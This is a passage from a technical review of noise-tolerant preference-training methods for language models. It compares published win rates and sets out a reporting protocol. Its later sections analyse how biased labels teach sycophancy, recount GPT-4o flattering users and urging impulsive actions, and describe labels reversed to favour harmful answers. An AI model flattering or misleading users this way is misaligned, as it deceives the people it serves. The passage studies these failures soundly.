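Two design choices make noise curves more reliable. The first is to give each pair a random number between 0 and 1 and flip its label at every noise level above that number. Pairs flipped at 10% then stay flipped at 20%, so the two points differ only by the added flips. The second is to calculate the chosen summary separately for each repetition, which gives the summary an error bar like any other score.

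Combining results from several noise levels can also improve the estimate of seed variation. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) trained models with three seeds on each of eleven mixtures of political data and pooled the standard deviations from all eleven. Pooling three seeds at each of five noise levels would lower the t multiplier from 4.30 to 2.23. Pooling works only if the spread across seeds is similar at every level and the runs at different levels vary independently. Independence is doubtful if the runs share seeds or label flips.

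### Averaging over data sets and models

Each combination of model, training data, noise level and test set gives one result, and the overall score depends on how the experimenter weights these results. Suppose a method wins 55% of the time on 805 prompts and 40% on another 80. Weighting every prompt equally gives 53.6%, which is above one half. Weighting the two test sets equally gives 47.5%, which is below it, and raises the standard error from 1.7 to 2.9 points because the small test now has half the weight. Equal weights for prompts suit a reader who cares about the tasks in proportion to their number of prompts, while a reader who cares equally about each type of task needs equal weights for test sets and more prompts in the small one.

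An average over many cells can still be imprecise, because cells that share a trained model, a random draw of label flips or a test set tend to err in the same direction. PLC-DPO's overall average covers 57 cells. If their errors had a pairwise correlation of 0.2, that average would be only about as precise as an average of five independent cells.

Average ranks avoid the problem of scores on different scales, but they ignore the size of the differences. A method that leads by 0.2 points on two data sets and trails by 10 on the third has the better average rank. Li's results for two model sizes show another weakness:

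| Method | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 54.4 (1st) | 76.4 (5th) | 3.0 |
| IPO | 52.2 (2nd) | 81.4 (3rd) | 2.5 |
| KTO | 51.2 (3rd) | 80.2 (4th) | 3.5 |
| DPO | 49.1 (4th) | 83.9 (2nd) | 3.0 |
| SimPO | 38.7 (5th) | 85.8 (1st) | 3.0 |

IPO has the best average rank but is not the best method at either model size. SimPO goes from last at one size to first at the other, which the average doesn't show. The order for the larger model is less certain because Li found no seed variation there to measure and trained only a small set of added weights instead of the whole model.

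The worst cells deserve attention because a method that does well on average may fail on one kind of data. But the lowest of many scores is low partly by chance. If ten cells have the same true win rate and each estimate has a standard error of 5.6 points, the lowest estimate will be about 8.6 points below the true rate on average. The experimenter should repeat such a cell with new seeds and, if possible, new prompts before calling it a weakness.

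#### Multiple comparisons

Testing many methods can likewise make some look better than they are by chance. If 19 methods are exactly as good as DPO and each faces an independent test at the 5% level, the chance that at least one test finds a significant difference is 62%. Li used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests and so requires a p-value below 0.0026. No method beat DPO by that standard. ORPO came closest, with a lead of 4.1 points and a p-value of 0.013, and SimPO was significantly worse.

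Li concludes that changes to the loss function bring negligible gains, but the experiment was too small to support this. Li says that five seeds gave an 80% chance of detecting a difference of one point. With DPO's standard deviation of 2.3 and the corrected threshold, the difference would have to be at least 5.5 points to have that chance of being detected. The average leads of 1.0 points for cDPO and 2.6 for IPO may therefore be real or due to chance. Li also used mathematics problems without added label noise, so the result provides little evidence about how well these losses resist flipped labels.

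### A minimal reporting protocol

Comparing two methods at five noise levels with five repetitions takes 50 training runs. In Li's tests, a DPO run with a 7-billion-parameter model took about six hours on one GPU, at an assumed price of $3 an hour. At that rate the 50 runs would cost about $900 before the judge's fees, although larger training sets would cost more. For that effort, a report should meet these conditions:

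1. **Plan:** Name the main comparison, the noise levels and the summary of the noise curve before training the final models.
2. **Tuning:** Give every method the same number of attempts, and use seeds and prompts for tuning that don't count towards the final result.
3. **Repetitions:** Use at least three repetitions, and preferably five, each with a new draw of flips and a new training seed. Give all methods the same flips, and check that different seeds really change the training.
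4. **Testing:** Use the same prompts, decoding settings, opponent and judge for every method, and keep the verdict on each prompt.
5. **Scores:** Publish the score of every run in every cell, including the clean condition, with the number of prompts and the rule for ties.
6. **Uncertainty:** Report the main difference with a 95% interval, calculated prompt by prompt, and state which sources of chance it covers.
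7. **Comparisons:** State how many methods and variants were tried, and correct for that number. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, handles both paired comparisons and this correction.

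## What the published comparisons found

No published comparison of noise-tolerant methods meets every condition of this protocol, and the testers have usually invented one of the methods they compare. Liang and colleagues tested their own method, ROPO, by training Mistral-7B on TL;DR and having GPT-4 compare its summaries with those labellers had preferred. In the 2024 version of their paper, flipping 40% of the labels lowered DPO's win rate from 63.0% to 49.6%, but ROPO's only from 79.0% to 75.8%.

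In that test, ROPO started 16 points higher and lost 3.2 points to the flips instead of 13.4. These advantages are separate, and in newer comparisons some methods have one without the other. Those comparisons come from the RE-PO, PLC-DPO and PORT papers and from *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which introduced UDPO, a DPO variant that allows for an assumed flip rate.

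| Work | New method | Models | Training data | Added flips | Opponent | Judge | Seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | RE-PO | Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B | Models' own answers to UltraFeedback prompts | None | Fixed reference answers | Language model | Not stated |
| Wang and colleagues | UDPO | Four models, 1.7 to 8 billion parameters | Anthropic HH, TL;DR, UltraFeedback | 0, 20, 40% | SFT model | GPT-5 | No spread in the results tables |
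| Cho and colleagues | PLC-DPO | Five models, 1.5 to 8 billion parameters | UltraFeedback and four other sets | 0–30% | DPO model | Mostly a reward model | Mostly one |
| Zhu and colleagues | PORT | LLaMA2-7B, Qwen3-4B | AlpacaFarm, Anthropic HH | 20, 30, 40% | SFT model | GPT-4 | Three on AlpacaFarm |

### Higher scores and smaller losses

Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-3-1.7B on TL;DR and the helpfulness part of Anthropic HH. The table shows win rates averaged over the two models and two data sets, with losses calculated before rounding.

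| Method | 0% flips | 20% flips | 40% flips | Loss from 0 to 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 76.7 | 69.7 | 59.7 | 17.1 |
| cDPO | 73.7 | 68.0 | 59.8 | 14.0 |
| IPO | 81.5 | 79.3 | 69.9 | 11.6 |
| rDPO | 84.3 | 79.5 | 75.0 | 9.3 |
| Dr. DPO | 84.5 | 82.6 | 75.8 | 8.7 |
| UDPO | 86.3 | 85.0 | 76.8 | 9.5 |

UDPO had the highest average score at every noise level. With 20% flipped labels it lost the least, only 1.3 points, but over the full range it lost slightly more than rDPO and Dr. DPO, so its lead at 40% flips comes from its higher starting score. cDPO lost three points less than DPO, but only because it started three points lower, and the two had the same score at 40% flips.

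The averages don't show how much results differ between data sets. With Llama-3.2-3B and 40% flips, Dr. DPO beat UDPO on TL;DR (82.9% to 77.2%) but lost to it on Anthropic HH (81.6% to 85.6%).

Noise already present in both data sets could explain why the robust methods score higher before any labels are flipped, but it can't easily explain the results for IPO, which has no correction for flipped labels. On TL;DR without added flips, Llama-3.2-3B scored 86.5% with IPO and 72.2% with DPO. The gap may reflect how far each method moved the model from its starting point, which also depends on β and the learning rate.

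Wang and colleagues found similar evidence in an experiment with reward models. They used the rDPO correction to train a separate reward model, which then picked the best of 20 answers written by the SFT model. Averaged over the data sets and noise levels, the correction raised the win rate from 75.5% to 75.7% for Llama and from 63.9% to 65.9% for Qwen. In DPO, the same correction raised the win rate from 71.4% to 84.7% for Llama and from 65.9% to 74.5% for Qwen. Picking the best answer only requires scores in the right order, and randomly flipping fewer than half of the preference labels shrinks the gaps between scores without reversing them. DPO also depends on how large the margins grow, so rDPO's benefit there may come as much from different training steps as from corrected preferences.

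Zhu and colleagues tested no condition without added flips, so their results can't show how much a method loses relative to unflipped data. They do show the change between 20 and 40% flips on the harmlessness part of Anthropic HH:

| Method | 20% flips | 30% flips | 40% flips | Loss from 20 to 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 59.3 | 56.8 | 53.4 | 5.9 |
| rDPO | 64.2 | 62.6 | 58.4 | 5.8 |
| Dr. DPO | 65.1 | 63.5 | 61.8 | 3.3 |
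| SamS, which selects pairs within each batch | 65.9 | 65.8 | 60.1 | 5.8 |
| PORT | 68.5 | 67.6 | 65.9 | 2.6 |

Here rDPO stayed about five points above DPO but lost just as much when the noise increased. PORT had both the highest score and the smallest loss. When flips were more likely on pairs with similar rewards, DPO's win rate at the 40% noise level hardly changed (53.5%), which fits Gao and colleagues' finding that the type of random noise has little effect on DPO. The robust methods lost more, with PORT falling from 65.9% to 62.5% and Dr. DPO from 61.8% to 58.5%.

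Zhu and colleagues had GPT-4 judge each pair of answers in both orders and dropped ties and contradictory verdicts, so these win rates come from at most 100 prompts. With 100 prompts, the standard error is about five points, which is larger than PORT's lead over Dr. DPO.

They also report a safety rate, the share of answers that a classifier labels safe. It adds little independent support, because methods with the same safety rate always have win rates within 0.6 points of each other, which is closer than two separate judgments on 100 prompts would normally agree. The classifier can also be too lenient. When asked how to push one's sister into a river, PORT's model gave a rambling answer about Mother's Day and a trip to a winery, which counted as harmless.

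The AlpacaFarm experiment used simulated human feedback with 30% of labels flipped. It was run with three seeds, so it gives a better indication of how much the results vary by chance. With LLaMA2-7B, PORT won 67.6 ± 1.8% of comparisons, SamS 64.8 ± 0.9% and DPO 56.8 ± 0.9% (± standard deviation). PORT's lead over DPO is clear, but the 95% interval for its lead over SamS includes zero. With Qwen3-4B, SamS was marginally ahead of PORT, 53.8% to 53.6%. The LLaMA2 figures for DPO and PORT are identical to those in the 30% column for Anthropic HH, although the training data and test prompts differ. This may be a coincidence, but it is a reason to replicate the experiment.

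### The average over 57 cells

Cho and colleagues report an average win rate of 60.5% for PLC-DPO, against 55.5% for the next-best method, rDPO. Each method was compared with a DPO model trained on the same data, so a method equal to DPO would score 50%. They trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback, HH-Golden and Nectar-60k, and one of the three also on ORPO-mix-40k. They consider Nectar-60k and ORPO-mix-40k, which are general collections, comparatively clean. They did not flip any labels in the training data. The average covers the results for each model and training set on up to seven prompt sets.

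| Training data | Cells | PLC-DPO | rDPO | ROPO | Dr. DPO | RE-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 21 | 60.7 | 45.4 | 59.6 | 50.2 | 48.0 |
| HH-Golden | 15 | 74.3 | 78.9 | 39.0 | 52.7 | 50.4 |
| Nectar-60k | 14 | 50.6 | 49.2 | 34.6 | 48.5 | 49.9 |
| ORPO-mix-40k | 7 | 50.2 | 48.1 | 48.9 | 49.2 | 48.8 |
| All cells | 57 | 60.5 | 55.5 | 46.7 | 50.3 | 49.2 |
| All except HH-Golden | 42 | 55.6 | 47.1 | 49.5 | 49.5 | 48.8 |

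HH-Golden accounts for 61% of PLC-DPO's lead over DPO, and UltraFeedback accounts for nearly all the rest. PLC-DPO and DPO score about the same on the other two data sets. rDPO ranks second only because of its HH-Golden score. Without that data set, rDPO has the lowest average in the table, and PLC-DPO's lead over the next method grows to six points.

HH-Golden replaces the preferred answers in Anthropic HH with better ones, so its labels should be unusually reliable, and it is surprising that noise correction helps there. With Mistral-7B trained on HH-Golden and tested on Anthropic HH prompts, PLC-DPO won 99.4% of comparisons against DPO, and rDPO won 98.9%. A DPO model that loses almost every comparison has probably broken down in training, so these results may show that PLC-DPO and rDPO avoid a failure of DPO that has little to do with wrong labels.

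A test of PLC-DPO's components also doesn't show why the method improves results. On UltraFeedback without added flips, removing the option to reverse a label lowered the average over four prompt sets from 59.0% to 51.6%, while removing the tie option lowered it only to 57.6%. Reversing labels may help by correcting errors already in the dataset, or only by keeping margins from growing too large.

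PLC-DPO scored below 50% in eight of the 57 cells, all with Qwen2.5-7B trained on Nectar-60k or ORPO-mix-40k. Its lowest score was 41.2% on MT-Bench, which has only 80 prompts. The lowest of 57 results will be low partly by chance, but ROPO's lowest score, 12.7% on 805 prompts, is too low for chance to explain. The average also leaves out two smaller models from the main experiment. With the smaller one, Qwen2.5-1.5B, PLC-DPO scored 42.5% on MT-Bench, the lowest of all the preference-training methods, and 45.8% on Anthropic HH.

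#### Repeated runs

The main experiment probably overstates how well PLC-DPO does in a typical run. In that experiment, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 65.7% across UltraFeedback, AlpacaEval 2 and Vicuna with the default configuration. The same configuration averaged 58.3% in a later test of different settings, where the best of 24 alternatives reached 64.4%. Part of the gap could come from comparing against a different DPO model or from a lucky run in the main experiment.

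Cho and colleagues also repeated the UltraFeedback training with three seeds:

| Method | AlpacaEval 2 | UltraFeedback | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 47.6 ± 2.7 | 46.9 ± 3.1 | 41.3 ± 7.8 |
| ROPO | 58.1 ± 0.9 | 55.8 ± 0.5 | 58.5 ± 2.5 |
| PLC-DPO | 59.4 ± 1.5 | 54.8 ± 1.6 | 66.3 ± 7.0 |

Both methods clearly beat DPO, but they are close to each other except on Vicuna, where PLC-DPO's results vary widely between seeds.

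The gap between PLC-DPO and ROPO narrows further with a different judge. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 compared the Qwen2.5-7B answers on 200 AlpacaEval 2 prompts, PLC-DPO scored 56.75% and ROPO 56.5%, a difference of half a comparison. On Vicuna, PLC-DPO still led ROPO by 61.25% to 55%, but its win rate was nearly 16 percentage points lower than with the reward model as judge.

#### Results with flipped labels

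For the noise tests on Nectar-60k and ORPO-mix-40k, Cho and colleagues trained the DPO opponent on the same flipped labels:

| Method and training data | 0% flips | 20% flips | 30% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLC-DPO, Nectar-60k | 50.0 | 56.5 | 72.3 |
| ROPO, Nectar-60k | 25.9 | 56.5 | 69.3 |
| PLC-DPO, ORPO-mix-40k | 50.9 | 60.5 | 69.5 |
| ROPO, ORPO-mix-40k | 50.3 | 62.0 | 68.7 |

The scores rise with noise because DPO, the opponent, gets worse. They therefore measure the advantage of PLC-DPO and ROPO over DPO, not how much quality either method loses. ROPO is a poor choice for Nectar-60k with its original labels but a good one after 30% of them are flipped. Its filter discards a fixed share of pairs even if few labels are wrong, which may explain the poor result on the original labels.

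Ties have a similar effect. When Cho and colleagues replaced up to 30% of the UltraFeedback pairs with pairs whose two answers had equal scores, PLC-DPO's lead over DPO grew from 8.3 to 18.5 points. RE-PO, which has no tie option, rose from 46.8% to 51.6%.

### Conflicting results for RE-PO

Cao and colleagues added RE-PO to DPO, IPO, SimPO and CPO and tested each with two models. The RE-PO version scored higher in all 24 comparisons on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, by 0.5 to 7.0 points. In Cho and colleagues' main experiment, however, RE-PO with Qwen2.5-7B scored below plain DPO on six of seven prompt sets, with a low of 36.5% on Anthropic HH.

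Qwen2.5-7B was RE-PO's worst case. Across all five models trained on UltraFeedback, RE-PO beat DPO in 17 of 35 comparisons, so the second group mostly found no difference. The group also found little benefit with flipped labels, where RE-PO scored between 49.4% and 55.1% against DPO trained on the same flips. Cao and colleagues did not measure win rates with added flips. They showed only that RE-PO can estimate how reliable the labels are after they add noise.

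The two groups' results conflict less than they appear to, because the groups measured win rates against different opponents. On AlpacaEval 2, RE-PO raised DPO's raw win rate against fixed reference answers from 28.6% to 33.0% with Mistral-7B and from 42.9% to 46.2% with Llama-3-8B. Under the Bradley-Terry model, these gains correspond to win rates of about 55% and 53% in direct comparisons with DPO. Cho and colleagues measured direct win rates of 47.3% and 49.0% with models from the same two families, so the groups' results differ by four to eight percentage points.

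Chance could account for some of this. In their main experiment, Cho and colleagues measured each win rate against a single DPO run. In their test with three seeds, they compared every model with the DPO model from the first seed. That model should score 50% against itself, so the other two DPO runs scored only about 39% and 35% on Vicuna, and about 47% and 44% on UltraFeedback. If the DPO model in the main experiment was as strong as that one, RE-PO's 43.8% on UltraFeedback with Qwen2.5-7B is no worse than a second DPO run might get.

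The choice of settings probably matters too. Cao and colleagues used an initial reliability of 0.9, which was also the best of four values on the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score they report:

| Setting | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 28.5 | 28.6 | 12.4 |
| RE-PO, initial reliability 0.99 | 30.9 | 31.7 | 12.3 |
| RE-PO, 0.9 | 35.5 | 33.0 | 14.7 |
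| RE-PO, 0.75 | 31.1 | 33.3 | 12.4 |
| RE-PO, 0.55 | 31.4 | 32.0 | 11.8 |

With the other three values, the length-controlled gain drops from 7.0 points to between 2.4 and 2.9, and the Arena-Hard gain disappears. Cho and colleagues ran RE-PO as published and did not tune its settings for their own models and data.

The training also differed. Cao and colleagues updated all of a model's parameters and used answers sampled from the model they were training, while Cho and colleagues trained a small set of added weights on answers from other models. Both groups trained for one epoch (one pass through the data) with batches of 64 pairs and a β of 0.01, so the number of passes can't explain the conflict. But one epoch may suit some methods better than others. When Cho and colleagues trained on the original Anthropic HH data, every method eventually got worse, though PLC-DPO started to decline much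 later than the rest.

Differences in implementation are another possible explanation, because Cao and colleagues describe the reliability update in two ways. Their algorithm updates the estimate after every batch, but their implementation notes place the update after the training epoch. With only one epoch, updating at the end would keep the reliability at 0.9 throughout training. Their results changed with the speed of the batch updates, so they probably updated after every batch, but another group could reasonably have built either version.

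Two other possible explanations are wrong. RE-PO estimates the flip rate itself, so neither group could have gained an advantage by supplying the right value. Cho and colleagues trained DPO and the robust methods themselves, so copied baseline scores aren't the cause either.

The UDPO results suggest that RE-PO's basic idea is sound. UDPO's loss is −log[(e^margin + a)/(e^margin + 1)], where a = ε/(1 − ε) and ε is the assumed flip rate. If RE-PO uses one fixed reliability of 1 − ε for all labels, it makes the same updates as UDPO. Wang and colleagues therefore in effect tested RE-PO with a tuned flip rate instead of an estimated one, and it beat DPO by an average of 9.6 points without flips and 17.1 points with 40% flips. The disagreement between the other two groups more likely comes from the reliability estimate, the settings or chance than from the loss.

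### Two methods called rDPO

The rDPO scores can't be combined across all these papers, because Cho and colleagues cite Park and colleagues' work on length for the rDPO they ran, rather than Chowdhury and colleagues' robust DPO. Cho and colleagues also don't give an assumed flip rate for it, which robust DPO requires.

In the Vicuna noise test, flipping 30% of the labels cut rDPO's win rate by about half, the largest drop of any method. On flipped Nectar-60k and ORPO-mix-40k, rDPO scored between 40.2% and 48.1% against DPO trained on the same labels. These results fit a method without noise correction better than one with it. By contrast, Wang and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues, who both cite Chowdhury and colleagues as the source of their rDPO, found that it beat DPO at every flip rate.

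This doesn't settle the question, because robust DPO with a badly chosen flip rate could also perform poorly. The only way to confirm which loss the developers ran is to check the code or ask them. Until someone does, neither rDPO's 55.5% average nor its collapse under noise should count as evidence about Chowdhury and colleagues' method.

### Unequal tuning

A new method can beat the baselines because its developers spent more effort tuning it. Wang and colleagues took the most care to avoid this, searching for the best hyperparameters for each baseline. This is fair to rDPO and cDPO, which depend on an assumed flip rate, but it may make them and UDPO look better than they would in ordinary use, because a developer with real data doesn't know the flip rate and may lack clean labels for tuning.

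UDPO may be easier to use in that situation. Wang and colleagues prove that it still finds the best solution if the assumed flip rate is too high, and a rescaled version did best in their tests when the assumed rate was high. However, the proof assumes that people would always agree on the better answer if nobody made mistakes. If 70% of careful labellers prefer one answer and no labels are flipped, assuming a flip rate of 40% makes UDPO treat that answer as certainly better.

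Cho and colleagues compared three presets for PLC-DPO on the same prompt sets they used for their results, and used the most aggressive one throughout. They ran the other methods with their published settings and a shared learning rate. When they changed PLC-DPO's constants one at a time, the 24 resulting settings averaged between 52.9% and 64.4%. All of them beat DPO, but changing a single constant moved the average by up to 7.4 points, far more than the gap between PLC-DPO and ROPO on UltraFeedback. Similar tuning might have helped ROPO or RE-PO as much.

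Zhu and colleagues chose PORT's two constants on separate validation data, which is better practice. In their search, the overall scale of the weights, γ, mattered much more than ρ, which controls how much the weights differ between tokens. With ρ at 0.3, raising γ from 0.5 to 1.5 increased the validation margin from 0.09 to 0.31. With γ at 1.5, the margin stayed between 0.26 and 0.31 as ρ varied between 0.1 and 0.5. DPO with β raised from 0.1 to 0.15 is therefore an important missing control.

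### Findings from independent groups

In each of the four newer papers, the developers' own method performs best or nearly best. Tests by other groups are therefore more informative, but they cover only the older methods.

| Method | Results from groups that did not develop it |
|---|---|
| rDPO | With added flips, beats DPO by 5 to 21 points in Wang and colleagues' tests and by 2 to 6 points in Zhu and colleagues' |
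| Dr. DPO | With added flips, beats DPO by 8 to 27 points and by 5 to 8 points in the same tests; equal to DPO on unflipped UltraFeedback |
| cDPO | Usually slightly worse than DPO without added flips; mixed results with them |
| IPO | Far ahead of DPO on TL;DR in one group's tests, about equal to DPO in another's |
| ROPO | Strong with added flips and on UltraFeedback; much worse than DPO on two data sets without added flips |
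| RE-PO | About equal to DPO |
| UDPO, PLC-DPO, PORT | None in these comparisons |

The best-supported result is that rDPO and Dr. DPO help when preference labels are flipped at random. Two groups that developed neither method found this using different models, data and judges. Cho, Kim and Kim also found that Dr. DPO ranked answers more accurately than DPO under random flips. The size of the benefit is much less certain, and which of the two methods does better varies from test to test.

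Two papers also report similar results for Dr. DPO on unflipped UltraFeedback, where it barely improved on DPO. Wang and colleagues found gains of only 0.2 and 0.4 points with two 8-billion-parameter models, and Cho and colleagues measured an average win rate of 50.2% against DPO. A developer who uses UltraFeedback as published should therefore expect little benefit from Dr. DPO.

As theory predicts, cDPO scored lower than DPO when no label flips were added, in all six of Wang and colleagues' comparisons and in 18 of Cho and colleagues' 21. With 20 to 40% random flips on Anthropic HH, Zhu and colleagues found cDPO four to five points better than DPO, but Wang and colleagues found no average advantage at 40%.

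One outside group's results support Liang and colleagues' claim that ROPO resists random flips. Wang and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues discuss ROPO but left it out of their experiments, so neither UDPO nor PORT has been compared with one of the strongest older methods. UDPO, PLC-DPO and PORT haven't been compared with one another either, and their published win rates can't be used to rank them because the opponents, judges and data all differ.

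## What the scores show about real alignment

Suppose a method trained on data with 20% flipped labels beats DPO on 60% of the test prompts. A developer who concludes that the method produces better-aligned models is relying on four claims, each of which needs its own evidence:

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What a noise benchmark usually supplies |
|---|---|---|
| The judge prefers the method's answers | Enough prompts, seeds and draws of flips | A win rate, often from one run |
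| The judge's verdicts reflect the intended preferences | Human verdicts on each model's answers, including cases where the pleasing answer is wrong | At most an overall rate of agreement with people |
| The test prompts represent real use | A sample of real requests, in realistic proportions | A few dozen to a few hundred public prompts |
| The model behaves the same way outside the test | Tests with long conversations, insistent users and tools, then monitoring after release | Usually nothing |

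More prompts and seeds make the win rate more precise, but they do little for the other three claims.

### What the benchmarks establish

A good noise benchmark changes only the labels, so it measures the causal effect of a known rate and type of label error on a particular model's answers, as scored by a particular judge.

These results are the evidence that DPO tolerates moderate random noise and that rDPO and Dr. DPO reduce the damage from heavier noise. They apply directly when labellers sometimes click the wrong button. They also help rule out methods, because random flips are the easiest errors to correct and a method that fails on them is unlikely to cope with harder ones. Success on random flips is much weaker evidence that a method will handle real errors, since many of those follow a pattern.

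### When most labellers prefer flattery

Suppose a user writes, "I'm sure water boils at 100 °C on the summit of Everest. Am I right?" One answer congratulates the user, and the other explains that water boils at about 70 °C there. Labellers choose the flattering answer in 60% of such pairs. Researchers call this kind of excessive agreement sycophancy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows formally that only pairs with one agreeing and one correcting answer can teach it, because other pairs don't compare the two kinds of answer.

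If these pairs make up 5% of the data set and all other labels are right, only 3% of the labels are wrong, which is less noise than most benchmarks inject at their lowest setting. But most labels on prompts of this kind favor the wrong answer, so collecting more labels makes that answer more likely to get a majority. The flattering answer gets most of the labels 63% of the time in a sample of 10 such pairs, and 97% of the time in a sample of 100. If 40% of the labels were flipped at random instead, the correct answer would get most of the labels at those same rates.

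Training then strengthens the preference. With unlimited data, DPO learns to prefer flattery with probability 0.60, which corresponds to a margin of log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. Since the margin is β times the change in log-odds, the log-odds of a flattering answer rise by 0.41/β. The figures in the table are calculated for an SFT model that is equally likely to flatter or correct the user and gives no other answers.

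| Loss | Learned preference for flattery | Flattering answers, β = 0.5 | Flattering answers, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.60 | 69% | 98% |
| cDPO, ε = 20% | 0.56 | 62% | 92% |
| rDPO, ε = 20% | 0.67 | 80% | 99.9% |
| ROPO, α = 14 | 0.88 | 98% | over 99.9% |

As with the labellers who favoured long answers, rDPO and ROPO strengthen whatever the majority chose, so both produce more flattery than DPO.

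A judge who shares the labellers' taste for flattery would reward a model that learned it from them. Suppose one model always flatters, another always corrects, and they are equally good on all other prompts. If 5% of the test prompts invite flattery and the judge prefers the flattering answer on 60% of those, the flattering model's win rate is 50.5%. With a judge who always preferred the correction, it would be 47.5%. The standard error on a 500-prompt test is 2.2 points, so the overall win rate would barely reveal the problem even with the second judge. A separate test with only the prompts that invite flattery would show it clearly.

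Checking whether labellers agree doesn't help either. If three people label each pair independently and the developer keeps only unanimous pairs, the share of labels that favour flattery rises from 60% to 77%. Labellers who work under the same conditions may also share a bias, and *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that quality control based on agreement doesn't remove it.

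Afzali and colleagues reversed some labels to favour harmful answers, which is a more dangerous systematic error. When 5% of the labels were reversed this way, rDPO's model had a harmfulness score of 3.38, slightly better than DPO's 3.51. At 15%, rDPO's model scored 3.96, the worst of the five methods, compared with 3.67 for DPO. Chance probably explains part of this, since cDPO's model became less harmful as the share of harmful labels grew.

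The paper's own method, CNRPO, had the lowest harmfulness at every level. It first trains the model on examples of the bias with a trigger phrase in each prompt, so the model shows the bias when the phrase appears. During the main training, CNRPO uses the model's preference with the trigger phrase to estimate how well the bias explains each label, and it makes smaller updates on labels that the bias explains. The developer therefore has to know about the bias and collect examples of it beforehand, and a general correction for noise can't replace that knowledge.

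#### How common is the bias?

The 60% figure is only an illustration, and the evidence from real labels is mixed. Earlier work found that people tend to prefer answers that match a user's views. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) looked for this tendency in three public data sets and found that most pairs were ties, with neither answer more agreeable than the other. In Community Alignment, a data set built to cover different cultures, 69.8% of 32,891 pairs were ties and the rest split almost evenly.

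Labels in Chatbot Arena and Anthropic HH often favoured the more validating answer, while labels in Community Alignment often penalized it. The paper concludes that the data could teach sycophancy, but only for certain mixtures of claims, users and instructions to labellers. This weakens the explanation that people generally reward flattery. It also means that a data set can look unbiased on average and still teach flattery on some kinds of prompts.

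Written instructions don't reliably prevent the bias in AI labellers. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) used several models to label answers according to Claude's constitution, a set of principles that explicitly discourages sycophancy, and then fitted a reward model with a separate term for each quality. The reward for sycophancy was positive with Gemma's labels, close to zero with Qwen's, and negative with GPT-OSS's. An experimenter who took Gemma's labels as the reference would count some flattering answers as correct. The separate terms did make the error visible, and a larger penalty on sycophancy made the reward model's ratings depend much less on whether users said they liked the content.

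### The GPT-4o rollback

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and such feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses." OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

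OpenAI thought that the user ratings might have contributed to the sycophancy, along with changes to how the model used memory and fresher data, although each change had looked beneficial on its own. It describes the ratings as often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. This early assessment didn't include an experiment that removed the changes one at a time, so it doesn't show how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings.

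OpenAI had tested the update on a small share of its users before the release. Such a test is much stronger evidence about real use than a noise benchmark, because users bring their own requests. These users liked the new model, and OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good too. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy and released the update because of the users' positive response. The users' approval was genuine, but it didn't measure what OpenAI intended. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published earlier the same week, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

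The OpenAI case shows why treating unwanted labels as random flips can miss the problem. A user who gives a flattering answer a thumbs-up has usually pressed the button they meant to press, so there is no accidental flip to correct. OpenAI instead added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking releases over behavioural problems even when user tests look good. The case doesn't directly test preference pairs or DPO, because a thumbs-up rates one answer without comparing it with a more honest one.

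### Disagreement that isn't error

Labellers can also disagree without anyone being wrong. Suppose 70% of people want a short answer to a question about their medication and 30% want a full explanation, and each person would make the same choice every time. If the benchmark uses the majority's choice as the reference label, the minority's labels look like a flip rate of 30%. rDPO with ε = 30% then trains the model to prefer the short answer with probability (0.7 − 0.3)/0.4 = 1. The correction treats the minority's consistent preference as noise and removes it. This would count as a success on the benchmark, because the model now agrees with the reference label every time.

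Asking the same people to label the same pairs again would distinguish disagreement from error. If everyone wanted the short answer but made random mistakes 30% of the time, a person who labelled a pair twice would give the same label only 58% of the time. If instead 70% of people consistently preferred the short answer and 30% the long one, each person would repeat their label every time. Two different people would agree 58% of the time in both cases, so comparing labellers with one another can't distinguish the two. A data set with only one label per pair, or with no record of who gave each label, doesn't contain the information needed to tell them apart.

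One reply is that a single deployed model must settle on some behaviour, and in a choice between two answers, always giving the majority's preferred one satisfies the most people. If 70% of people prefer the short answer, a model that always gives it satisfies 70%, while one that picks at random in the same proportions as the population satisfies only 58%. Some disagreements also have a right answer, and a model need not say that water boils at 100 °C on Everest just because a minority believes it.

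But the reply depends on everyone having to get the same answer, and users can state their preferences, either unprompted or in response to a question from the model. After the rollback, OpenAI wrote that, with 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, "a single default can't capture every preference," and planned to offer several default personalities. A developer still needs a default for users who express no preference. Choosing that default is a policy decision, and a developer who applies a noise correction to the minority's labels makes that decision without noticing.

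Counting people also leaves out how much they care. If the 30% who want an explanation care three times as much as the others, the full answer does more good overall (30 × 3 = 90, against 70). To account for differences in strength, Imai and colleagues' MixDPO replaces DPO's fixed β with a range of values learned from the data. In their tests on PRISM with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, MixDPO improved the average margin across groups of labellers without lowering the overall margin much. However, β is always positive, so varying it changes how strongly the model prefers an answer but not which answer it prefers, and the model would still favour the majority's answer when a minority has the opposite preference.

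### What AI labellers pass on

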